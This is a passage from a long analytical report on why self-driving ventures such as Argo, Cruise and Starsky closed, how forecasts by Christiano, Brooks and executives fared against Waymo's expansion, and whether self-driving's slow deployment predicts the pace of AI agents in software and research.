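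Uber has come back to self-driving as an investor and a marketplace. It invested in Wayve in 2024. In 2025 it agreed to put $300 million into the carmaker Lucid, as part of a plan for robotaxis that use driving software from the start-up Nuro, and began offering Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta. The Lucid stake is less than ATG used to cost Uber in a year. By holding small stakes in several developers, Uber can profit if any succeeds and doesn't bear the whole cost if one takes ten years longer than planned. Its reported refusal in 2026 to fund MOIA fits this approach, since the money would have gone to a service that still used safety operators.

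### Which obstacle ended which venture

The grid below gives a judgement, for each venture, on whether removing one obstacle and leaving the others in place would have kept it in business. "Money" means a backer willing to pay for longer. Nobody can rerun the closures to check these judgements, so the words in brackets show how much confidence each one deserves.

| Venture | Unreliable technology | Money | Regulation | Crashes and lost trust |
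|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starsky | Perhaps (low) | For about two years (fairly high) | No (high) | No (high) |
| Uber ATG | Probably (medium) | Perhaps (medium) | No (high) | Probably not (medium) |
| Kitty Hawk | Unclear (low) | Probably not (medium) | Probably not (medium) | No (high) |
| Argo AI | Probably (fairly high) | Probably (fairly high) | No (high) | No (high) |
| Cruise | Perhaps (medium) | Perhaps (medium) | Probably not (medium) | Probably (medium) |

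The evidence is strongest for the regulation column. Starsky, ATG and Argo all had somewhere they could legally drive, and Waymo obtained every permit in San Francisco that Cruise needed. Cruise is rated only "probably not" because California suspended its permits, though Cruise also stopped operating in states that had not ordered it to.

Cruise is the only venture with a likely yes in the last column, and its answers in the other columns are uncertain. If its software had kept the car still after the collision, the car would not have dragged the pedestrian, and most of what followed would not have happened. A backer with Alphabet's profits might have paid to rebuild. Better software, a richer backer or more trust could each plausibly have been enough to keep Cruise going, so it is hard to single out one binding constraint, though trust is the strongest candidate.

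Kitty Hawk's row has no "likely yes." Larry Page funded it for 12 years, longer than Google and Alphabet funded Waymo before the public could ride in it, so it had the most patient funding of any venture in the grid. It spent those years moving from one aircraft to another. Patient funding helps only when a company works steadily towards one product, a condition that none of the four explanations includes.

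Argo's row has two likely answers because its closure showed that faster engineering and longer funding were two ways to close the same gap. The same is largely true of ATG, whose cars were far from driverless when Uber needed a profit by 2021.

Waymo's survival doesn't show how much each factor mattered, because the company had nearly all the advantages at once. It started first, its cars have the best published safety record, and its parent is among the richest companies in the world. These advantages also reinforced one another, since years of funding paid for the driving and engineers that improved the cars. Because Waymo is the only survivor of this kind, nobody can say how a company with its software but a backer no more patient than Ford would have fared.

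The other survivors add a little evidence. Zoox lasted with poor early disengagement figures and a wealthy parent company. Aurora had no wealthy parent, but it raised money at the right time and chose an easier first market. Argo, ATG and Cruise all had large companies behind them and still closed, so a wealthy parent was not enough. At most, these cases suggest that a venture needed a backer able to keep paying after the promised date had passed, and a system that kept improving enough to justify another year of funding.

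## How forecasts of self-driving turned out

An observer in 2019 could not have predicted from disengagement counts which robotaxi companies would last. Forecasts with dates are easier to check, and many of the dates have now passed. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made one of the clearest forecasts, because he bet money on it.

### Christiano's bets

In early 2016 Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving ride-hailing would be available to the public in 10 American cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen such bets, because nearly everyone he talked to disagreed with him. That April he put the chance at 60%, which meant an expected gain of 20 cents for every dollar he staked. By mid-2017 he put it at 50% to 60%, and by 2018 at under 50%.

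He lost every bet. In July 2023 he thought only Waymo's service in Phoenix might meet the standard. Cruise was also giving rides in a few cities, but people had to join a waiting list, and many of its San Francisco users could ride only at night and in half the city. Even counting those cities, the total would have been well short of ten.

Forecasters often grade a probability with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Christiano's 60% forecast scores 0.36, worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%. A sceptic who said 10% scores 0.01.

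The sceptic's advantage is smaller than those scores suggest. A 60% forecast implied a 40% chance of the outcome that occurred, and the sceptic's 10% forecast implied a 90% chance. The result therefore favours the sceptic's view by 2.25 to 1, which is weak evidence. The dozen bets don't strengthen it, since they were all on the same event. Christiano said in 2023 that, given his evidence in 2016, he should have said 30% to 40%, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%.

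### When the tenth city arrived

Soon after Christiano lost the bet, a reader asked whether he would bet again, on July 2028, and he said yes. His median forecast was that a member of the public could hail a self-driving car in 10 of the 50 largest American cities in 2.5 years, around the end of January 2026. He had first written "2 years" and changed it within a minute, and he told readers to take that as a measure of how stable the forecast was.

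His forecast was off by only a month, by Waymo's own count. The company opened in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando on 24 February 2026, and Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) put the total at 10 commercial metropolitan areas. Associated Press' *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (2026) gives the same figure.

But Waymo's count doesn't match Christiano's definition. Orlando is not one of the 50 largest cities, and in the four new places Waymo admitted only people it had invited from a waiting list. Christiano probably would not have counted rides limited to a waiting list, because in July 2023 he described Waymo as only "close to" offering public rides in San Francisco, where it was already taking riders from a waiting list.

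Waymo dropped the lists over the following months. It announced on 4 August that anyone in Dallas could hail a car, after nearly 150,000 people from the list had ridden there (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). Houston followed on 20 August. On 14 October, Waymo announced the same for San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (*From the road*, 2026). The date Waymo reached its tenth city depends on how the cities are counted.

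| What counts as a city with service | Date of the tenth | Months after Christiano's median |
|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan areas, including those open only to invited riders | 24 February 2026 | 1 |
| The 50 largest cities, with Mesa and San Jose counted apart from Phoenix and San Francisco, open to anyone | 4 August 2026 | 6 |
| Metropolitan areas open to anyone | 20 August 2026 | 7 |
| The 50 largest cities, one per metropolitan area, open to anyone | 14 October 2026 | 8.5 |

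The last row is probably closest to what he meant, which makes his 2023 forecast eight to nine months too early. That is a small error for a forecast made 2.5 years ahead by someone who said he knew only what companies had announced. The 2016 bet could be met in any 10 American cities, and by the third row's measure it came true a little over three years late. He had expected it to take about seven years, and it took more than ten.

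Even the last row involves some judgement. In Austin and Atlanta, passengers book through Uber's app and can ask for a Waymo, but may get a human driver. Without those two cities, the count on 14 October would be nine or ten, depending on whether Tampa, which ranks close to fiftieth, makes the list. Counting every municipality separately would inflate the number, because Waymo's Phoenix service covers nine of them.

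Some of Christiano's bets had a harder condition, that the cars could handle more than half of a city's commutes. He proposed calculating this by multiplying the share of days with drivable weather by the share of commuters' homes and workplaces inside the service area. His median for that version was 3.5 years, or about the end of January 2027.

Waymo is unlikely to meet the forecast in time. Its Dallas service area covers 47 square miles and about 281,000 of the city's 1.3 million residents. Even if that area held 60% of the city's jobs as well as a fifth of its homes, it would cover only about 40% of commuters' homes and workplaces. The service areas in Houston and San Antonio include about one in seven residents. San Francisco, Miami, Atlanta and Austin probably meet the forecast's standard, and Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Diego may, for a total of at most seven cities.

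### Company deadlines

Companies missed their dates by more than Christiano missed his. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Rodney Brooks, 2026) lists 20 predictions that executives made around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none had come true, even late. Brooks, a roboticist who taught at MIT and co-founded the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, does not count a car that gets remote help as fully self-driving. Under a looser definition, some of the 18 might have come true late.

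Ford set a 2021 target for Level 4 self-driving, but Ford-backed Argo gave its first driverless rides in May 2022, and only to employees. GM told investors in 2017 that it would start a robotaxi service in 2019. Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in June 2022, about two and a half years after that deadline, and only at night in part of San Francisco. Starsky planned to have 25 driverless trucks by 2020 but never had more than three test vehicles.

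Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has set the most dates for self-driving. In 2016 he promised a drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 with nobody touching the controls. In 2019 he said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Tesla's robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car.

Musk's more recent dates have been wrong too, though by less. Brooks records that in 2025 Musk promised that by the end of the year Tesla would have 500 cars in Austin and service in Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston. By November he was promising only to double an Austin fleet of about 30. None of the six other cities had service when the year ended. Eleven months later Tesla was running cars without a supervisor in Dallas, Houston and Miami, and with one in the San Francisco area. Up to October 2026, its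 cars had driven about 3.3 million miles unsupervised in total, less than Waymo drives in a week.

Waymo also expected to grow much faster than it did. In 2018 it announced orders for up to 20,000 electric Jaguars and up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans. It bought about 3,500 Jaguars, retired the last of the minivans in 2023, and had 4,488 vehicles when it recalled its whole fleet in November 2026. The orders were upper limits, but the fleet was still only about a twentieth of their combined total. Ventures that closed will nearly always have been too optimistic about when they would succeed, so the over-optimistic forecasts at Argo, Cruise and Starsky would be unsurprising even if the industry as a whole had been realistic. Waymo survived and its early forecasts were also too optimistic, which suggests the problem wasn't limited to the ventures that closed.

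Waymo has been much better at predicting a year ahead. It promised to open in Austin and Atlanta in 2025 and did. It promised five more cities for 2026 and had opened them all by 24 February. It added Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, bringing the total to 14 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Its forecast of demand was worse. In February its co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said Waymo was on track for more than a million rides a week by the end of 2026, but in the autumn it was providing a little over half a million. Waymo controls when it opens in a city, subject to regulators, but not how many people ride.

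### How optimistic were the experts?

Christiano disputes the usual view that these missed deadlines show people in the field were wildly optimistic about self-driving. Almost everyone he talked to in technology and academia thought 50% was too high for his ten-city forecast. Three of them worked on self-driving cars and thought the idea seemed crazy. He thinks the evidence of wild optimism consists of vague headlines, Musk's statements and the high valuations of self-driving companies, which even a modest chance of success could justify.

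He is right about valuations, because an investor could think Argo would probably fail and still pay what it was valued at in 2020, $7.25 billion. Suppose the investor thought Argo would be worth $100 billion if it worked, and wanted a 15% yearly return. Leaving aside the money Argo had yet to spend, that price would make sense if the investor gave it a 29% chance of success in ten years, or a 15% chance in five.

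His sample of experts is less convincing because it is small and comes from his memory of conversations in which he took the optimistic side, so people who agreed with him had less reason to argue. The bets are better evidence, since about a dozen people staked their own money on the sceptical side. Executives are an even more skewed sample, because those with no date to announce don't make headlines, and those raising money have a reason to choose an early date.

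The two samples are compatible because companies announced dates that were too early and many informed people did not believe them. The sceptics were right about July 2023, but most never said when they expected the cars. If some expected a wait of 20 years or more, their forecasts were further off than Christiano's.

### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks published sceptical forecasts on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every year since. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. He has promised to continue grading them until 1 January 2050. His latest grading, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, is undated but mentions events up to 24 July 2026.

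In his predictions, he assumed that driverless cars would need no human help. Remote staff sometimes advise Waymo's cars, so for years he refused to count them as driverless. In the latest post he counts Waymo-style services for only one prediction, the one about 50 cities. The table counts them for all his main predictions about driverless taxis.

| What Brooks predicted for the United States | No earlier than | What happened | Result |
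|---|---|---|---|
| First service in a major city, with fixed stops and limits on hours and weather | 2021 | Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix's suburbs in October 2020 | Wrong by three months, if suburbs count |
| Service in 10 major cities | 2025 | Between February and October 2026 | Right |
| Service in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | About 20 in late 2026 | Almost certainly right |
| Service between any two points in part of a major city | 2032 | Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024 | Wrong by about eight years |

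Brooks's best forecast was about when self-driving service would reach ten cities. It did so a little over a year after the earliest date he allowed, and when he made the forecast, companies were promising it years sooner. His original wording also required that people drive the same cars at other times, which has not happened anywhere, so he could claim to have been too optimistic.

His worst forecast was for a service that takes riders between any two points. He concedes that Waymo's San Francisco service looks like the one he had forecast for 2032, but he does not count the forecast as a clear miss, because humans still help the cars and Waymo is less flexible than a human driver about where it stops. His point about the stops is reasonable, since the cars rarely dropped him at his door on the two dozen Waymo rides he took in 2025.

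The objection about human help is weaker. The CPUC's figures for California come to 4.9 stops with remote help per 1,000 miles, or about one every 200 miles, whereas Brooks reports a belief that cars call for help every few miles. The figures may leave out requests that a car makes without stopping, but the difference between the two rates is large. Remote help also shouldn't disqualify a service in San Francisco if it no longer disqualifies one in 50 cities.

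A "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event happens too soon. Brooks correctly predicted that freeways would have no lanes reserved for driverless cars before 2021, but there are still none, and he would have been just as correct if he had said 2019. He points this out himself, and says that overall he was a little too optimistic. He also made one prediction with a deadline, that a major city would ban parking and human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and he now thinks it is in grave danger of being wrong.

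Brooks was too pessimistic about how soon Tesla would deploy robotaxis. In January 2026 he wrote that they were "not on a path to becoming a real service", and that a version without a steering wheel was years away from any realistic deployment. Tesla began selling rides in such a car, the Cybercab, eight months later. By November it had driverless service in eight cities in Texas and Florida. Its fleet is small and NHTSA is still investigating the Cybercab's certification, so Brooks could yet be right about the business.

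### Forecasts made at closure

Founders, who have to persuade investors that the wait is short, tended to expect success too early. People who shut ventures down may have tended to expect it too late, since they had a reason to say that nobody else would succeed soon either.

Only two of the closures came with a forecast specific enough to test. When Seltz-Axmacher closed Starsky in March 2020, he thought supervised learning would probably level off before it matched a human driver, leaving Level 3 as the practical limit. He also wrote that the consensus was now that self-driving cars were at least ten years away. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public less than seven months later. It had been carrying some passengers without safety drivers in the Phoenix suburbs since 2019.

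Starsky's founder was too pessimistic about whether engineers could build a Level 4 car, but his forecast has held up better for trucking, his own business. Aurora started hauling freight without a driver in 2025, five years after Starsky closed, and then put an observer back in the seat. The ten years he mentioned run until 2030, and driverless trucks are still rare. It is hard to say whether he was right about supervised learning, because developers have since changed their methods greatly. Waymo's 2020 service came before most of those changes, but it had the help of detailed maps and a small, sunny area to drive in.

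In October 2022, Ford's Lawler forecast that self-driving was "five years plus" from becoming a meaningful business, which means October 2027 at the earliest. Like Brooks's predictions, the forecast sets no latest date, so it will be wrong only if such a business arrives sooner.

With ten months left, Ford's forecast looks about right. Half a million rides a week at about $20 each would bring Waymo roughly $520 million a year. That is a real business, but probably not yet a profitable one after development costs. The service is also not in mass use. The areas Waymo served in October 2026 had about 11.3 million residents, or 3% of Americans, up from 1.65 million in February 2024.

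One forecast that gave too late a date and one that has held so far can't establish that people who close ventures are too pessimistic. GM, Uber and Kitty Hawk gave no date when they stopped, so their expectations can't be checked. The two forecasts also concerned different things. Seltz-Axmacher doubted that cars could drive themselves well enough, and Waymo proved him wrong within a year. Ford doubted that anyone would soon make money from self-driving cars, and four years later Waymo has still not published the figures that would show whether it does.

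## Does the delay in self-driving carry over to other AI?

Robotaxis took more than ten years to get from a convincing demonstration ride to operating in ten American cities. Forecasters disagree about whether other AI systems, such as chatbots and programs that write software, will take similarly long to deploy. They disagree mostly about agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, such as finding a bug in a program, fixing it and testing the fix.

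### The case for a similar delay

Karpathy bases much of his view of agents on his five years at Tesla. In October 2025 he told Patel that this would be the decade of agents, in response to people in the industry who were calling 2025 the year of agents. He wanted an agent that a company could employ like an intern, but the agents of the time did not remember what they were told and were poor at using a computer, among other problems. He estimated a decade by intuition, after about 15 years of watching forecasts in the field.

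He thinks the gap between demonstration and product is widest where failure does the most harm, and he includes software that people depend on, since a mistake in it can leak the personal data of millions. He therefore expects agents to need their own "march of nines", the slow work of raising reliability from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, and to need it across a wider range of situations, because software engineering involves many more tasks than driving. He also expects legal and insurance questions, and people finding ways to obstruct agents, as protesters have stopped robotaxis by putting traffic cones on them.

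In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general argument. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. New methods have to become products, people have to adopt the products, and organisations have to change how they work, and each stage can happen only so fast. For example, factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines.

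In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor used self-driving as an example of slow product development. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the software again. Safety limited how much each round could expand on the last, so the process took more than two decades. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) repeats that human and organisational change will set the pace, while calling AI transformative and expecting its abilities to keep improving quickly. It cites self-driving as a case of people resisting a technology that is safer than human drivers. The 2025 explanation fits the closures better, since Argo and ATG ended because the engineering was taking too long, and public resistance played little part.

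An older paper used the closures directly. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, estimated the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be doing nearly all valuable work, at human cost or less, by 2043. They listed ten things that would have to happen, gave each a probability that assumed the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied:

0.6 × 0.4 × 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.46 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.4%

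They called self-driving "child's play" compared with AGI and took its difficulty as a warning. They collected 31 predictions about self-driving, going back to 1940, and graded 27 as too optimistic and the rest as undecided. They also pointed out that Uber, Lyft and Argo had given up, and argued that nobody could judge the technology's prospects better than the companies and investors who had spent about $100 billion on it.

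The closures are weaker evidence than that. Ford could decide to stop waiting even if another company would get the technology working a few years later. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also wrote that Waymo had not reached human-level performance after 14 years, but the IIHS figures for 2021 to 2024 contradict that, at least for injuries. Their conclusion depends little on self-driving, which bears mainly on their first two steps, inventing the algorithms (60%) and finding a way for AI to learn faster than people do (40%). Even if both were certain, the overall probability would rise only from 0.4% to 1.7%. The largest single reduction comes from the cost of computing, which they gave a 16% chance of falling far enough.

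### The case that driving is unusual

Christiano, who lost his bets on robotaxis, thinks people generalise too much from the single example of self-driving. Most minutes of driving are easy, and the most important part of the job is avoiding mistakes in the rare dangerous ones. Few other jobs depend so much on vigilance. A software engineer can write tests and think again before anyone uses the code, and doesn't have to make thousands of snap judgements in a row. When an exceptional moment matters in such work, it is more often a chance to do something valuable than a risk of disaster.

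He also doubts that driving is an easy problem. Humans evolved to perceive the world and react to it quickly, so driving may be as hard to automate as engineering or science even though it feels effortless to people. If so, AI could become a good engineer before it became a good driver. Christiano still thinks that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is larger than test scores suggest and will recur throughout machine learning. In 2023 he gave transformative AI about a 30% chance of arriving by July 2033, and said that experiences like self-driving had tempered his forecast.

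Patel suggested other differences to Karpathy. Much of the decade went into teaching cars to see and to handle situations slightly different from those in their training. Large general models already have some of that common sense, so moving one into a new line of work might be like taking a working robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. A car also has to react at once, which limits the size of its model, while an agent doing office work can take longer and use a far larger one. Finally, running another copy of a model costs much less than building another car.

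Karpathy accepted the point about cost, saying that "bits are a million times easier" than anything physical. He was less sure about common sense, because he thought language models still had many gaps and nobody knew how much general ability they brought to a new task.

### What a failure costs

A robotaxi can kill someone when it fails, while a chatbot's bad answer usually wastes a minute. The harm from software errors ranges between these extremes. Karpathy made an exception for "vibe coding", in which a person lets AI write a program without looking closely at the code, but not for software that handles other people's data.

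Agents' speed makes the requirement stricter. Patel mentioned that a human driver makes a mistake about once every 400,000 miles, or every seven years, and that a coding agent held to that standard would be much harder to release. If a company ran 100 agents, each ten times as fast as a programmer, they would do seven years of one person's work in less than three days. If they made serious mistakes only as often per task as a person who makes one every seven years, they would make two or three every week.

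Most tests of AI count how often a model gets a question right on one attempt, which resembles a demonstration. A model can do well on such a test and still be unreliable in regular use. For example, a model that answers correctly 97% of the time would be right on five tries in a row only about 86% of the time, if its errors are independent. That is about one and a half nines by the first measure and less than one by the second.

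The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper, co-written by Kapoor and Narayanan, that proposes that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. Someone who relies on an agent needs the reliability figure.

Some inconsistency is easy to fix. Running the same model three times and taking the majority answer would cut its error rate from 3% to about 0.3%, and an office agent usually has time to do this. But the method fails when the model makes the same mistake every time, much as seven Waymo cars with the same software drove into the same closed freeway lane on one day.

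### Whether someone can catch the error first

Christiano's argument depends on people checking the work before it does harm. Software is a good place to test this because programmers already have a system for checking changes. A programmer submits a change as a pull request, a colleague reviews it, and the company later sends users a new version, called a release.

AI has increased how much code developers write much more than how much software they release. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. A Chinese summary of the study, Huxiu's *MIT与沃顿研究：AI编码智能体显著提升代码量但发布版本仅增20%* (2026), reports that the economists studied 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026. Agents that work alongside a developer raised lines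 of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Tools that only complete the line a developer is typing raised lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%.

The economists explain this with an elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily one input can replace another. If it is 1 or more, enough extra code could raise output without limit even if the human work stayed the same. They estimated it at 0.25 between the code that AI helps to write and the human work that follows, such as review and distribution. To see what that implies, let C be the amount of code and H the amount of human work, each as a multiple of its earlier level. With equal weights on the two, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, the number of releases becomes

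Y = [½ × C^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3)]^(−1/3)

times its earlier level. The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25.

| Code written | Releases if human work stays the same | Releases if human work rises by half |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | +21% | +68% |
| Three times as much | +24% | +82% |
| Ten times as much | +26% | +89% |

Going from twice as much code to ten times as much adds only five percentage points while the human work stays the same. Starsky's remote driving, with one person watching one truck, had the same limit.

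Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same obstacle with different data. They used records of 300 million work events at 718 companies and relied on differences in when the companies adopted AI tools. Coding assistants and agents made programmers more productive, but the gains did not fully reach software output. With agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes.

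One company avoided the queue for human review by having people review a smaller share of its code changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers after their employer ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer roughly doubled, while the share reviewed by humans fell from 89% to 68% and the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Reviewers still commented on about three pull requests a month, but they approved about twice as many without comment. Late in the study, the company began letting AI review and approve some changes automatically.

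The share of changes that the company later had to undo fell slightly, which supports Christiano. Testing and automated review seem to have caught ordinary faults even with fewer people reading the code. Karpathy's worry is about rare, severe faults, and the study provides less evidence about those. If each developer submitted 1.8 times as many changes, and the share without human review rose from 11% to 32%, then about five times as many changes per developer went through without a person reading them. A security hole in one of them might go unnoticed for years, and the company wouldn't undo the change until someone noticed the problem.

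### What another copy costs

Each robotaxi costs perhaps $100,000 to $200,000 and gives about 20 rides a day. An AI company can offer a new model to all its customers on the day it finishes training, and spread the training cost over all of them. It can also show its backers revenue from the current model while it develops the next one, whereas Argo had no paying driverless customers when Ford gave up on it.

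More money is at stake than in self-driving, though, because running many copies of a model takes data centres. Karpathy expects office work at scale to need a great deal of computing. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta planned to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under the researchers' direction. That is about 30 times what GM put into Cruise in total. If revenue grows more slowly than these companies expect, their investors could face the decision Ford did, with far more money involved. When Patel asked about this, Karpathy recalled the railways and the telecoms networks of the late 1990s, whose owners built them long before there was enough demand. He still thought people would find uses for the computing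 power.

Patel's argument about copies also applies only to software. An AI system that stacks shelves or cares for patients needs a body, and someone has to manufacture, insure and repair each body, so robotaxis remain a close comparison for such work.

### Who has to give permission

A company can release a chatbot in most countries without government approval, while Zoox waited four years to carry paying passengers in a car without a steering wheel. Some other uses of AI do need approval. Regulators in the United States supervise medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems.

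Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or setting insurance prices, and most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They attribute this largely to safety, because it is hard to anticipate how a complex model will behave in every condition. Their example is a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions in testing partly relied on the doctors' own diagnoses.

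People who expect faster change reply that a sufficiently capable AI system could solve its own deployment problems by adapting to each organisation and learning on the job, a position Sarma and colleagues set out alongside the opposing one. This is plausible for problems inside a company, such as old software or untrained staff, but it is harder to see how it would work for permission, which depends on someone else's decision. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain.

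The five ventures are a reason not to make too much of this, since rules seem to have been a smaller obstacle for them than engineering and money. Most software companies don't face a regulator at all. A bank or hospital still has to satisfy its own lawyers and insurers, but each can decide for itself, so one cautious institution doesn't hold up the others.

### Learning from use

An AI system improves fastest when it can try something, see whether it worked and easily try again. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, according to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. The computer could score each game immediately. A driving system can practise in simulation, but a company needs a fleet and years of driving to find out what the simulation leaves out.

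Much other work falls between chess and driving, depending on how easily a computer can check the result. A computer can run a program's tests or check each step of a formal proof, but it can't easily tell whether a legal strategy or a reorganisation was a good idea. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. Agents have improved very quickly on the easily verified tasks. The research organisation METR measures the length of software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Sarma and colleagues report that the length of the longest tasks agents complete half the time doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. A 50% success rate is still far below 90%, the first nine of reliability, so the trend shows how fast demonstrations are improving more than how soon agents can work unsupervised.

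Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, and that companies hesitate to share private data with AI developers. An agent may therefore have to learn each industry, and sometimes each company, separately. Patel's comparison with a new city suggests that this needn't take long. Waymo's record supports that, since the company took 11 years to open its first public driverless service but later opened in four cities on one day. However, those cities had similar traffic laws and roads, and the cars still drove into closed freeway lanes. Moving from software to accounting, for example, is a much larger change than moving from Phoenix to Dallas.

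### Working under a human supervisor

Ford left Argo partly to work on Level 2+ systems, which could reach customers sooner because the driver stays responsible. Most AI products have also started by leaving the user responsible. A robotaxi with a safety driver saves no labour, but a lawyer who checks a chatbot's draft would be working anyway, and the chatbot's developer doesn't pay for the checking. Chatbots reached deployment, in the sense used for vehicles, almost as soon as companies began selling them.

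This is probably the main reason why AI has spread so fast. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that people adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer or the internet, and that at least 700 million people use leading systems every week. The share of American workers using AI rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by the middle of 2025. But adoption is uneven. More than half of working-age people use AI in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, compared with under 10% in many poorer countries. In the United States, reported use ranges from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture.

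Narayanan and Kapoor object that such figures measure how many people have tried AI, not how much they rely on it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they wrote that "deployment is not diffusion", where diffusion means that a technology has spread through society and changed how people work. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. Those figures are from 2024 and 2025, and use has surely deepened since, but they still show why counting users exaggerates AI's effect on the economy.

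Both sides have good evidence, but they are measuring different things. AI that assists a person who stays in charge has spread much faster than robotaxis did. The analogy with self-driving is about the next step, when the person stops checking the AI's work.

The move to unsupervised use can happen gradually, without anyone deciding on it. ATG, for instance, cut its test crews from two people to one and seldom checked on the remaining person. The reviewers in He and colleagues' study approved twice as many changes without comment when the volume of code doubled. They may have had more changes that needed no comment, since the share of faulty ones did not rise. But a low error rate also encourages automation complacency. A company could then believe it has a human safeguard when its agents are in effect unsupervised, before they are reliable enough for that.

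### AI used inside laboratories

Some argue that AI could matter a great deal before it reaches the people who might use it, because the companies that develop it can use it to develop better AI. If AI systems could do most of that research, each generation would help build the next, and years of progress might take months or weeks. Sarma and colleagues point out that this could happen inside a laboratory while the rest of the economy changed slowly, so outsiders might not see it coming.

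Self-driving is a poor guide to this possibility, because most of the obstacles that delayed it are missing. A laboratory doesn't need a permit or customers to use its own model for research, and it already employs experts who can supervise the work. A failed experiment usually wastes only computing time, though an agent with access to the internet or to important systems could do more damage. The 0.4% estimate doesn't apply either, because it concerns AI cheap enough to do most human work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders noted that cost and scale would be irrelevant to a danger that needed only one exceptional act.

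Narayanan and Kapoor answered in 2025 that better AI can't remove limits outside it. A laboratory with a brilliant model would still have to turn it into products and persuade people and institutions to change, and they think most benefits and risks arise only then. They conceded in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. Their reply is strong on economic growth but weaker on models that a laboratory uses only internally, which could still cause harm through a security failure or through what their owners did with them.

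By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues had made AI self-improvement one of their main research subjects. They had asked agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This is evidence that AI can't yet replace researchers. It doesn't rule out a large speed-up, since agents could write the code and run the experiments while people choose the questions and judge the results.

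The software studies suggest that even ten times as much code would raise the output of AI research by only about a quarter, if human judgement and computing time are as hard to replace there as review is in ordinary programming. Laboratories may do better, because they can afford to automate the review as well and many of their results are easy to measure. Sarma and colleagues also warn that more automation might only keep progress at its present pace if new ideas are becoming harder to find.

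Outsiders have little data on AI's contribution to AI research. They could follow the progress of Waymo and Cruise because robotaxi companies had to report crashes to NHTSA and, in California, test disengagements and passenger rides. The equivalent records for AI research, such as how much of the work agents do and how much they speed it up, belong to the labs. Most public information comes from interviews with the labs' own researchers, who have reasons to make AI's contribution sound large.

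## Estimating the time from a demonstration to broad deployment

Based on one flawless ride around Palo Alto in about 2014, Karpathy thought that self-driving was very close. A forecaster can do better in six steps, by separately estimating each part of the time from demonstration to broad deployment.

1. Name the event, precisely enough that two people would agree on the date it happened.
2. Estimate how often the demonstrated system fails, and how rarely it may fail in real use.
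3. Count the nines between those two rates, and multiply by the years one nine takes.
4. Add time for proof, approval and building capacity, counting overlapping work only once.
5. Allow for the developer closing and another taking over.
6. Repeat with fast and slow assumptions, and give the range.

### Naming the event

A forecast can shift by decades depending on which event it predicts. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to deploy the machines.

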